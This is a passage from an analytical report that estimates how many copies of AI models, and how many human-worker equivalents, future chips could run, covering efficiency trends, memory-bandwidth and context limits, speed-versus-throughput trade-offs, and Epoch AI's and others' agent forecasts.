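The comparison between GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B shows how much factors other than compute per token can affect price. MacAskill and Moorhouse give GPT-3.5 a size of 175 billion parameters, and the Llama model has 8 billion, so compute per token fell 22-fold while the price fell 500-fold. The remaining 23-fold fall in price must have come from cheaper chips, more efficient use of them and lower margins. Compute per token fell about 6.5-fold a year over the 20 months between the two releases, which would support 16-fold yearly growth in the number of copies. But GPT-3, which was the same size as GPT-3.5, was trained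 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, too little data for its size. Part of the saving probably came from correcting that imbalance, which developers could do only once.

Tadepalli needs a rate of efficiency progress that excludes hardware gains, and also uses the estimate for science from *The Price of Progress*. That estimate covers few models and a short period, so Tadepalli averages it with three estimates from training and gets 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

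The table shows how each rate affects the result if inference compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Basis for the yearly fall in compute per copy | Fall | Growth in copies, one year | Growth in copies, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule with threefold algorithmic progress | 1.7x | 4.3x | 80x |
| Tadepalli's average | 2.5x | 6.3x | 250x |
| *The Price of Progress*, rounded | 3x | 7.5x | 420x |
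| Roodman's price fall, after removing cheaper chips | 8.7x | 22x | 10,000x |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 10x | 25x | 16,000x |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, with post-training | 30x | 75x | 420,000x |

The best single estimate is 7.5-fold a year, because it uses the cost of whole tasks and removes both hardware gains and most of the effect of competition. It is still uncertain, since the 90% interval for science implies growth of between about 4-fold and 17-fold a year. After three years, 25-fold yearly growth gives 37 times as many copies as 7.5-fold growth.

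### The case for a higher rate

Defenders of the 25-fold figure could point to Roodman's more recent data, in which prices fell 13-fold. Removing the effect of cheaper chips leaves an 8.7-fold fall, which would support 22-fold growth in copies. This assumes that profit margins stayed the same, but *The Price of Progress* suggests that they changed for competition mathematics.

They could also argue that the relevant ability will be new, so when AI first matches human researchers, the cost of running it at that level may fall as quickly as it has for other newly reached abilities. This is plausible, because the first system to reach a new level is often wasteful and developers have strong reasons to improve it. But an unknown part of the early fall in price comes from sellers dropping a launch premium. Once a level of ability is two years old, the price falls 4.7-fold a year, or about 3.2-fold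 after removing the effect of cheaper chips. This is close to the open-weight estimate, so growth of 7.5-fold a year fits established abilities better than new ones.

A third defence is that counting only arithmetic understates how much chips have improved. The capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Multiplying that by three gives about 14-fold growth in copies. However, the factor of three comes from adjusting prices only for improvements in arithmetic, so it may still include some of the benefit of better memory. If it does, this calculation also counts part of the hardware progress twice.

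The wider argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does not depend on 25-fold growth. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year after it matches human effort. The number of human researchers grows about 4% a year, so an AI population growing 7.5-fold a year would still increase far faster.

### More copies or better ones

These rates apply to an ability that some model already has. As models improve, users move many of their tasks to newer models, so the savings on the old ability matter less.

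*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model to a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the same budget. The same distinction applies to running models. A company can use an efficiency gain to run more copies at the old level of ability or better copies on the same chips. In the 25-fold calculation, the entire gain goes to running more copies at the old level.

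A company can also split its compute between running more copies at the old level of ability and running a new model. Suppose it runs 1,000 copies of a model, and over the next year its inference compute grows 2.5-fold while the compute needed per copy at that level falls to a third. If it uses all its chips to run copies at the old level, it can run 7,500. If it uses half of them for a new model that needs as much compute per copy as the old one did, it can run 1,250 copies of the new model and 3,750 at the old level.

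New models often use more compute per task. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. If margins stayed constant, even a threefold rise in cost would mean about 4.3 times as much compute per question each year, since chips also got cheaper. With 2.5 times as much inference compute, the best model could then answer about 60% as many questions as the best model of the year before. These estimates rest on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and many users choose cheaper models.

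Zhu's data are closer to what buyers pay. Over the period Zhu could measure, the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than the price per token fell. If the price per task stays constant, the number of tasks grows only as fast as spending, about 1.7-fold a year when inference compute grows 2.5-fold.

How much users gain from paying more depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* estimates that, with the cost of the test held constant, scores on GPQA Diamond would have improved about half as fast as the record scores. On software engineering and competition mathematics, scores at a constant cost rose nearly as fast as the record scores. A developer with a fixed set of chips could therefore have made its copies much better at those two kinds of work without running fewer of them.

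The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the growing use of inference compute is a lasting burden, because developers pay for it every time a model runs but pay for training only once. In a reply, Epoch AI argues that the burden may not last, since the cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly. This is true for any one capability, but users who always want the best model may still face high costs, because each time an old capability becomes cheap, a newer and more expensive one is available.

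The choice of model can affect the number of copies more than several years of hardware growth. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents based on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion based on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Inference compute growing 2.5-fold a year would take about four years to increase by the ratio between those two counts.

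For dangerous abilities, the access effect matters even if most users have switched to more capable models. The developers with the most compute tend to reach a new ability first, so few organisations can initially run many copies with that ability. If the compute needed per copy then falls threefold a year, after three years an organisation with 4% of the original developer's chips could run as many copies at that level as the developer could at the start, provided it can get a suitable model.

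## Memory and speed: many slow copies or fewer fast ones

The same chips can run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones, and very fast copies produce much less text in total. An estimate based only on FLOP misses this trade-off. It also tends to overestimate the number of copies, because chips that run language models often spend more time fetching data from memory than doing arithmetic.

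As calculated earlier, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can do enough arithmetic to produce 10,000 tokens a second with a model of 50 billion parameters, all of them active. But the chip also has to read every parameter from memory to produce a token, because the processor can hold only a tiny part of the model. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 50 gigabytes (GB). An H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to AI chips, delivers roughly 3,600 GB a second. Reading the model once takes about 14 milliseconds, so a single copy produces only 72 tokens a second and uses less than 1% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

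### Sharing the parameters among copies

Running many copies in a batch makes better use of the chip, which reads each parameter once and uses it to produce a token for every copy. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token for the simplest case, a model on a single chip working with short texts:

**time per token = max(p·N / B, 2·N·b / C)**

The chip needs p·N/B seconds to read the parameters, where p is the number of bytes per parameter, N is the number of parameters and B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The arithmetic takes 2·N·b/C seconds, where b is the number of copies in the batch and C is the chip's FLOP/s. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the longer of the two times determines the speed.

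The two times are equal when b = pC/2B, which is 139 copies in the example. Up to that number, adding a copy does not slow down the others. With 139 copies, the chip produces the full 10,000 tokens a second, or 72 for each copy. Beyond that, total output stays the same and each copy gets a smaller share, so 1,000 copies would each run at 10 tokens a second. A FLOP-based estimate is therefore about right if the batch is large and the texts are short.

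### Context fills the memory

Copies share the model's parameters, but each has its own context, the text it is working with. The chip stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. Each copy has its own cache, and the chip has to read all of it each time the copy produces a token.

In its study of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI uses figures that imply a cache of about 35 kilobytes per token for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters. Suppose the 50-billion-parameter model needs the same and the chip has 90 GB of memory. Loading the model leaves 40 GB for caches.

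| Context per copy | Copies that fit | Tokens a second per copy | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 570 | 18 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 tokens | 57 | 40 | 2,300 |
| 100,000 tokens | 11 | 41 | 450 |

At 40 tokens a second per copy, an estimate based on FLOP would give 250 copies regardless of context length, but memory limits the number to 57 if each copy has 20,000 tokens of context, and to 11 if each has 100,000.

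Copies with long contexts run at about 40 tokens a second here because they fill the memory, and the chip takes 25 milliseconds to read all 90 GB for each token a copy generates. Nvidia's later B200 has about twice the memory and twice the bandwidth, so reading its full memory takes almost as long. Newer chips of this kind can hold more copies, but the copies run no faster if they fill the memory.

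*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) forecasts the number of AI agents from shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because memory is such a tight limit.

### A whole rack of chips

Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, which together read 576 terabytes a second. Kimi is a sparse model, but different copies use different parameters, so for a large batch the chips have to read nearly all the parameters. At four bits per parameter, they read 500 gigabytes every step.

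Each request in the model has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The rack first processes the input, a stage called prefill. It can process all the input tokens in parallel, so prefill takes a lot of arithmetic but little reading from memory. Producing the output takes a lot of reading but little arithmetic. The rack can therefore process the input of some requests while it produces output for others. Epoch AI's formulas give these results:

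| Copies on the rack | Tokens a second per copy | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 1,740 | 380 | 667,000 |

Going from one copy to 870 slows each copy by a third and raises total output almost 600-fold. Beyond that point, arithmetic limits total output, so more copies don't raise it. With 25,000 tokens of input, the rack reaches this limit at 130 copies, because longer inputs take more arithmetic.

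Real systems are slower. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 and found that the runs achieved about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory bandwidth, with an extra delay of 5 milliseconds at every step. That delay alone limits a copy to 200 steps a second, however few copies share the rack.

Speculative decoding produces more than one token per step. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps those that match its own predictions. With a fixed number of copies, this roughly triples generation speed, but total output rises only 1.6-fold to twofold because the technique doesn't speed up prefill.

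Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. This 40-fold difference probably overstates how much long inputs would reduce the output of AI agents. Epoch assumes that the chips process the whole input for every 1,000 tokens of output, but an agent that works on one task for hours can reuse most of its cache from one step to the next.

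### Splitting a model over more chips

A developer can make each copy faster by splitting the model over several chips, so that each chip reads only part of it. But the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer of the model, and this takes longer when more chips take part. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, which ignores the KV cache, the added delay is:

**delay per token ≈ layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1)**

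The next table applies this to the 50-billion-parameter model, assuming that it has 80 layers and that each group of chips serves 139 copies.

| Chips sharing the model | Reading time | Communication delay | Tokens a second per copy | Copies per chip | Total tokens a second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 ms | 0 | 72 | 139 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 3.5 ms | 0.6 ms | 243 | 35 | 8,400 |
| 16 | 0.9 ms | 1.9 ms | 359 | 9 | 3,100 |
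| 64 | 0.2 ms | 4.5 ms | 213 | 2 | 460 |

Splitting the model over four chips more than triples the speed of each copy and reduces total output by only about 15%. Each copy runs fastest when the model is split over around 12 chips, and it runs slower with 64 chips than with 16.

Without communication delays, a provider could repeatedly quadruple the speed of each copy by accepting half the hardware utilisation each time. Erdil finds that this fails mainly because the delays grow with the number of chips. In the simplified model, running a large model at its highest possible speed costs about three times as much per token as running it the cheapest way, assuming there are enough users to keep the batch full. The fastest Nvidia-based services in 2024 produced about 150 tokens a second with Meta's Llama 3 70B and 400 with the smaller Llama 3 8B, within a factor of two of the simplified model's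 predictions.

Top speed rises more slowly than memory bandwidth. In the example, eight times the bandwidth would raise top speed only about 2.6-fold, unless communication between chips also became faster. Growth in computing power is therefore a poor guide to how fast a single copy can think.

### The calculation in AI 2027

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) worked out both ends of the trade-off for a future AI company. The forecast is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Dean assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters running on 1,000 specialised chips that the company would design in-house. Each chip has 17.8 TB of memory and can read 720 TB a second from it.

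To run as many copies as possible, the company puts the whole model on each chip:

1. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 5 TB.
2. Dean sets aside about 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for KV caches. With an average context of 20,000 tokens, Dean estimates that this is enough for 440 copies, or 440,000 on all 1,000 chips.
3. For each token, a chip reads 5 TB of parameters and 11 TB of caches. At 720 TB a second this takes 22 milliseconds, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second.

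To make the copies fast, the company splits the model across groups of ten chips and runs only ten copies on each group, so the 1,000 chips run 1,000 copies. For each token, a group reads 5.3 TB at a combined 7,200 TB a second, so each copy produces about 1,350 tokens a second.

| Setting | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many slow copies | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
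| Few fast copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Each fast copy runs 30 times as fast as a slow one, but together the fast copies produce only about a fifteenth as much as the slow ones. Most of the loss comes from the small batch, because each group of chips has to read the entire model for every ten tokens it produces.

Dean forecasts a setting between these extremes for early 2027, with 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second on about 4,000 of the chips. The numbers fit four chips sharing each model and serving 300 copies. Total output would be 69 million tokens a second. That is 87% of what the same chips would produce with as many slow copies as possible, and each copy would be five times as fast. By this calculation, a moderate increase in speed reduces total output only slightly, but the highest speeds reduce it greatly.

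### How much of the forecast is guesswork

The chip is Dean's projection and did not exist when the forecast appeared. Dean "naively" predicts the size of the model from a training run about 1,000 times as large as GPT-4's. The 6% share of the company's computing power used to run AI researchers is a best guess, and so is the chosen balance between speed and number of copies.

The calculation also leaves out some limits. If each of the 440 copies on a chip produces 45 tokens a second, the chip must perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Dean rates the chip as equal to 100 H100s, whose combined peak in 4-bit arithmetic is almost exactly that speed, so the slow setting would need 100% utilisation. At 50% utilisation, each copy would produce about 23 tokens a second, and the fast setting would yield about a seventh of the slow setting's output instead of a fifteenth.

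The speed of 1,350 tokens a second requires ten chips to exchange data without delay. For an AI model with 250 layers, as Dean assumes, Erdil's simplified model of these delays would add 4.3 milliseconds per token and reduce the speed to about 200 tokens a second. Erdil's figures are for Nvidia's hardware. A chip designed for fast inference might have much shorter delays, but probably not zero.

The number of copies also depends on compressing the KV cache. For the dimensions Dean gives, an uncompressed cache in 4-bit numbers would take 250 GB per copy, so only 44 copies would fit on a chip. Fitting 440 requires tenfold compression. That is realistic, because Kimi K2.6 already stores each token of context in about a thirty-fifth of the space Dean allows, although it is also a smaller model.

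Judging by recent models, the parameters will probably take up less memory than Dean assumed, and the context will take up more. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as similar in size to Anthropic's Fable 5. In the paper's tests of coding agents, half of all requests had more than 88,000 input tokens, over four times Dean's average context.

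For late 2027, the detailed table in Dean's forecast gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, while the summary at the start gives about 1 million copies at 500 words (about 670 tokens) a second. Both assume that the company uses 6% of its computing power for this work, but total output is about 2.6 times as high in the summary. The table is better to cite because it also gives the number of chips and the size of the model, which by then has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters.

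### Speeds in practice

Tests on current hardware show the same trade-off. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that MLCommons, an industry group that runs hardware tests, published in November for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems:

| Requests at once | Tokens a second per request | Total tokens a second | Wait for the first token |
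|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 31.9 | 48,929 | 9.2 seconds |
| 5 | 160.9 | 804 | 0.2 seconds |

Each request runs about five times as fast in the second test as in the first, but total output is only a sixtieth as large. This loss is much greater than Erdil's factor of three, mainly because five requests are far too few to fill a batch. Ninety percent of requests meet the wait times.

Serving agents with long contexts at 200 tokens a second is already difficult. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, a regularly updated comparison of AI hardware, covers four GPU systems running DeepSeek V4 Pro as a coding agent. None of them could reach 200 tokens a second per user, though some, including Nvidia's B300 and GB300, could with 8,000-token inputs. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 49 billion active parameters, so Dean's 230 tokens a second for a 10-trillion-parameter model looks optimistic for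 early 2027, unless much faster hardware arrives.

Smaller models can run far faster. The testing firm Artificial Analysis chose target speeds for its benchmark that match those of services on sale. In its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the targets for DeepSeek V4 Pro are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, while those for OpenAI's much smaller gpt-oss-120b go up to 2,000.

Some special-purpose chips avoid the memory bottleneck by keeping the parameters on the processor. According to Dean, Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate, reads 21,000 TB a second, almost 6,000 times as much as an H100. But it holds only 44 GB, half as much as an H100, and costs $2 million to $3 million. At four bits per parameter, Dean's model of 10 trillion parameters would need at least 114 of these chips, even without room for context, and they would cost more than $200 million. Such hardware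 is better suited to running a few very fast copies than a large population.

### How many agents fit on a chip

Benchmarks that replay real coding agents' work come closest to counting copies directly. In AA-AgentPerf, each simulated agent works through up to 200 steps, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis keeps adding agents until the system misses a target for speed or for the wait before the first token. This gives forecasters the figure they need, the number of agents per chip at a stated speed.

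AgentX, the benchmark from Quilici and colleagues, replays coding sessions with much longer contexts. In one comparison using DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight B300 chips served 384 sessions at once and eight B200 chips served 196, or about 48 sessions per B300 and 24 per B200. The testers chose these loads, which were not the most the chips could handle at a given speed. Some sessions may also have been waiting for a software tool to finish rather than producing text.

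An estimate based only on the chip's FLOP/s would be far higher. A B300 performs roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 4-bit numbers, enough for about 3,000 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 50 tokens a second. Even if the chip could handle several times the tested load, this estimate would be more than ten times too high.

The B300 has only 50% more memory than the B200, but it held about twice as much context in the tests, 43 million tokens against 22 million, because the model's parameters take up the same amount of memory on both systems. At four bits each, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters need about 800 GB, which leaves roughly 740 GB for context on eight B200s and 1,500 GB on eight B300s.

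When the fast memory is full, a server can move the caches of inactive agents to ordinary memory or disk and fetch them when the agents resume. Otherwise it has to process their text again. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested this with 512 coding sessions on eight B300s, or 64 per chip. Nexithon Technologies reports that adding shared flash storage raised output 3.7-fold and increased the share of requests that received a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. WEKA has an interest in this result, but the gain shows how much useful work a memory shortage can prevent.

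### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026 because FLOP/s had become a poor measure of how much inference a chip can do. The index also accounts for memory and communication between chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It estimates how much of a fixed set of agent tasks each type of chip could handle and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents.

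A GB300 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit FLOP/s as an H100, but on this index it has about 25 times the capacity to run agents. Communication accounts for part of the difference. GB300s in racks of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight, although the processors have the same design. A large rack can spread one copy of the parameters over many chips, which leaves more memory on each chip for context.

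Gains were large in other tests too. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports a 20-fold improvement in AA-AgentPerf over the H100's generation. Part of that gap may come from software, because Nvidia supplied the settings for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis prepared those for the older H200. The advantage also depends on the model. On the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as an H100.

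Li combined the index with chip sales data to get the 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity for agents, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. If agents keep using the same model with the same amount of context, the 4.6-fold figure is the better estimate of growth in the number of agents the chips could run. Epoch AI's earlier projection of 3.4-fold growth relied on longer trends, in which computing power grew 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth grew 4.1-fold.

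Better software can raise capacity without new chips. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's software gave B200s running a DeepSeek model three times the peak output they had with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. This is a company's result for its own product, but the reported gain is larger than a year's growth in the world's computing power.

A forecaster can multiply the 4.6-fold growth by a separate software gain only if all chips in the index were rated with equally good software. If the older chips were rated with poorly tuned software, the 4.6 already includes some of that gain. Estimates of how fast the cost of a task falls also include better serving software, so multiplying by both the software gain and one of these estimates would count it twice.

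The gap between 4.6 and 2.6 comes from replacing older chips with much better ones, so it should shrink as older chips make up less of the total. Suppose the world has 10 H100s and 2 GB300s, and companies add 10 GB300s in a year. Computing power rises from 15 to 40 H100-equivalents, or 2.7-fold. Capacity for agents, with each GB300 counting as 25 H100s, rises from 60 to 310, or 5.2-fold. If computing power grows 2.7-fold again the next year, all of it from GB300s, capacity for agents grows only 3.2-fold. Another year of 4.6-fold growth would require faster chip sales or a new generation of chips that improves on the GB300 much more in capacity for agents than in FLOP/s.

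## Turning tokens into workers: estimates for 2025 and 2027

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware to deploy about 7 million "digital workers". Other conversion methods used by forecasters would give figures from 350,000 to 400 million for the same hardware, because they count different amounts of AI output as one person's work.

The basic calculation is:

**workers = tokens produced per day ÷ (tokens per hour of human work × hours a person works per day)**

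Forecasters can estimate the number of AI tokens from chips or usage data, but people don't produce tokens. To convert tokens into workers, a forecaster has to choose a human equivalent, such as written words or silent thought, and then decide how many AI tokens achieve as much as one token's worth of human work. The estimate also depends on whether the count includes text that models read or only text they write.

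The result applies only to tasks that the AI can do, and it depends on how often the AI succeeds. If a model completes a task half the time and its failures are obvious, each finished task takes twice as many tokens, so the number of workers halves. If a person has to check every result, some of the human work remains.

### How many tokens OpenAI produced in 2025

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's output in two ways, treating all of it as the work of GPT-5, the company's newest model at the time. The hardware estimate has four steps:

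1. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used around 44% of them for inference, or roughly 480,000.
2. At 5% to 30% utilisation, in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, these chips perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day.
3. GPT-5 probably has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP.
4. The chips can therefore produce roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

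The usage estimate starts with ChatGPT, which handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier. That growth suggests about 4 billion a day by September. At an average of 4,000 tokens each, those messages add up to 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI assumes that companies using OpenAI's models in their own software add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion.

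Combining the two methods gives a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI considers this plausible because Google's models reportedly processed about 35 trillion a day in July 2025. However, Google's published totals very likely include the text its models read, as Epoch AI notes in its study of a possible compute crunch. If Google's models read eight tokens for every one they wrote, a ratio the study uses, they wrote only about 4 trillion a day.

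### Five yardsticks for the same tokens

In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner assumes that people think at about 100 tokens a minute. He bases this on the pace of internal monologue and means it only as a rough order of magnitude. Epoch AI, like Steinhardt, puts the speed of thought at 380 words a minute, which comes to about 30,000 tokens an hour, or 240,000 in an eight-hour day. Davidson's figure of 10 tokens a second, or 36,000 an hour, is slightly higher.

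All three yardsticks assume that one AI token is worth one token of human thought. Epoch AI tests this assumption with data from METR, a research organisation that times people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. If a person thinks at 30,000 tokens an hour, GPT-5 needed between 3 and 33 tokens for each human token.

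The fifth yardstick compares computation instead of text. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day could run about 116,000 systems of that size around the clock, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Each would work as many hours as three people on eight-hour shifts, so the number comparable with the other yardsticks is about 350,000.

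| Yardstick | Tokens per hour of human work | Eight-hour workers at OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a minute (Aschenbrenner) | 6,000 | 400 million |
| 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 30,000 | 80 million |
| 10 tokens a second (Davidson) | 36,000 | 66 million |
| GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks | 100,000 to 1 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith) | – | 350,000 |

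The brain yardstick gives the lowest count because GPT-5 needs about 1 trillion to 5 trillion FLOP/s to produce text at the speed of human thought, at least 200 times less than Carlsmith's estimate for a brain. If GPT-5 can do a task with that little arithmetic, the brain yardstick greatly undercounts the workers available for it. The yardstick makes more sense for a future AI whose size and token use are still unknown.

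METR's tasks provide the closest thing to a direct measure of work, since each finished task can be compared with the time a person takes to do it. But they cover only software, and the number of AI tokens per human token varies widely between kinds of work. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, as estimated from the person's thinking time. Epoch AI therefore combines the METR result with the thinking-speed result to reach its median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is near the middle of the METR range, so the thinking-speed result seems mainly to raise the upper end.

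Epoch AI concludes that 7 million more workers would be too few to cause explosive economic growth, even if they could do every job. Seven million is more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million employees, but the world's working population is several hundred times larger than 7 million.

### Why the yardstick matters more than a year of growth

Switching from thinking speed to the most demanding METR figure lowers the estimated number of workers 33-fold. According to Li, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, hardware growth would take about 2.3 years to offset the reduction. Going from the lowest estimate in the table, 350,000, to the highest, 400 million, would take more than four and a half years.

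The choice can therefore change when a forecast reaches a given number of workers. Suppose OpenAI's computing power keeps growing fourfold a year and nothing else changes. The company would pass 100 million workers in about two months if it started from 80 million, but would take two years and eight months if it started from 2.4 million.

If Epoch AI's estimates of the number of workers in 2025 and 2027 are too high or too low by the same factor, the growth rate between those years is still correct. But the number of tokens per task can change as developers release new models. If hardware allows four times as many tokens a year but each task takes three times as many, the number of workers grows only 1.3-fold.

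Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 shows how much assuming few tokens per worker can raise the count. He expects the chips not reserved for experiments and training new models to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers day and night. At 100 tokens a minute, 100 million researchers produce 14.4 trillion tokens a day. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI was already producing more than that in 2025. If Aschenbrenner's AI researchers needed as many tokens for an hour of human work as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, 14.4 trillion tokens a day would equal the work of 1.8 million to 18 million people working eight-hour days.

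### Tokens read and tokens written

Published token totals are a poor substitute for the 19 trillion in this calculation, because they often include text that models read, and agents read a great deal. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, compared with 1.4 trillion for human users. Most of the agents' tokens are text they have already seen.

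Agents reread so much because they work in many short steps, and at each step the model receives the whole history of the task again. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the history ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received about 5 million tokens in total. Counting all 5 million as work would overstate the amount of new text about 50-fold.

The KV cache saves the chips most of the repeated arithmetic. In the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed, the chips could reuse cached results for more than 95% of the input. The cached text still takes up memory, even though it requires little new computation.

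Counting input tokens would be fairer if the human benchmark also included reading. People read about 240 words a minute, and an office worker may read far more than they write. But the comparison would still overstate how much work agents do, because people don't reread every document and message about a project before typing each new line.

### How many agents the chips shipped through 2027 could run

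Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate avoids tokens and counts running sessions. Li and Bye define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The estimate has three steps:

1. Forecast how much high-bandwidth memory manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips companies can make.
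2. Convert the memory into the number of GB300-equivalent chips that it could supply.
3. Multiply by the number of agents that each GB300-equivalent can run at once.

For example, a GB300 has about 288 GB of this memory, so 2.88 billion GB would be enough for 10 million chips. If each chip ran five agents, there would be 50 million agents. These numbers only illustrate the method. It needs a separate agents-per-chip figure for each model, because models differ in size and in how much memory their contexts use.

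Stewart reports a result of about 30 million to 170 million agents on frontier models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as about 140 million to 720 million full-time employees. Each agent would work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times the roughly 40 hours of a full-time employee. Dividing the employee figures by 4.2 gives 33 million and 171 million agents, which round to the reported range.

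The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cheaper open-weight model. Together, these agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees, roughly one for every person alive. By comparison, the United States has about 342 million people, roughly 100 million of whom do knowledge work.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate assumes that people work eight hours a day, seven days a week, so an AI running nonstop equals three workers instead of 4.2. Assuming a five-day week would raise the 2025 figure from 7 million workers to almost 10 million full-time employees. Accounting for holidays would raise both estimates a little further.

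Counting hours also equates an hour of an agent's time with an hour of a person's, however much the agent gets done. Epoch AI's spot checks in spring 2026 found that leading models produced about 30 to 60 tokens a second. At 40 tokens a second, an agent that never paused would write 144,000 tokens an hour. That is the work of almost five people if measured by thinking speed, or between one seventh of a person and 1.4 people by the METR yardstick. The 33 million agents could therefore do the work of between 20 million and 660 million full-time employees.

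The 2025 and 2026 estimates should not be combined into a growth rate, because one covers a single company's inference chips, while the other covers three years of worldwide chip production and assumes that every chip runs agents. If each H100-equivalent supported about 15 workers, as in the 2025 estimate, the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would support around 290 million workers. That is within the later estimate's range for all chips shipped through 2027, even though those chips will have several times as much computing power. The later estimate gives fewer workers per unit of computing power, probably because agents have much longer contexts than ordinary chats and some newer models are larger.

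### From capacity to agents at work

The number of agents running will be much smaller than the number the chips could support. Li and Bye warn that construction and other problems could delay data centres in bringing the hardware online. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI notes that owners may never install some of the chips they receive, and finds that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips grows between 4.0-fold and 4.5-fold a year. At fourfold growth, much of the total has always shipped recently, so a three-month installation delay leaves about 30% of it uninstalled and a six-month delay leaves half.

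Developers also need chips for training and experiments. OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power for inference, according to Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. Epoch AI also finds that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading laboratories, so the worldwide share available for frontier agents is smaller. Li and Bye use 20% as a cautious figure for the share of computing power that earns revenue from inference.

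Some of the remaining capacity is idle because customers want more agents during working hours than at night. A provider with enough chips for the busiest hour has spare chips for the rest of the day. Anthropic has responded by reducing customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraging them to use its models at other times. The 5% to 30% utilisation in the 2025 estimate doesn't include this idle time, because it describes only chips that are busy serving customers.

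The next table applies these reductions to the frontier estimate. It assumes a three-month installation delay and, purely for illustration, that customers use half of the capacity.

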